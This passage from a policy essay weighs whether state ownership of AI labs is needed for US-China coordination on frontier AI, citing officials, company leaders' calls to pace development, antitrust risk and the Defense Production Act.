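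The American lead gives both governments further reasons to hold back. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He thought the relationship might not support much more than September's results. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. State ownership would not remove these incentives.

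Political will and rivalry seem to explain more of the record of the talks than private ownership does, but that record covers only modest agreements. Neither government has publicly proposed a joint ceiling on training runs, which would require much more control over companies than those agreements did. American officials may be avoiding the subject partly because they know they could not enforce a ceiling at home. If so, their lack of control over companies is limiting the talks in a way that public statements would not reveal.

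### When companies ask for coordination

Some people inside the companies want governments to do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies also asked for coordination in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

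In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

These appeals weaken the idea that private owners are bound to oppose an agreement, though asking for coordination is much easier than giving up revenue. A company can admit evaluators without slowing down. An agreement to slow down would cost it far more, and competitors who privately agreed to do so could face an antitrust case. Washington can reduce that risk without buying the companies, because the Defense Production Act gives them some antitrust protection when they carry out government-approved voluntary agreements.

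Global cooperation is harder for companies to arrange than for governments. Amodei could slow Anthropic's training, but he could not promise Beijing that OpenAI and Google would slow theirs. A government with a licensing law could make that promise.
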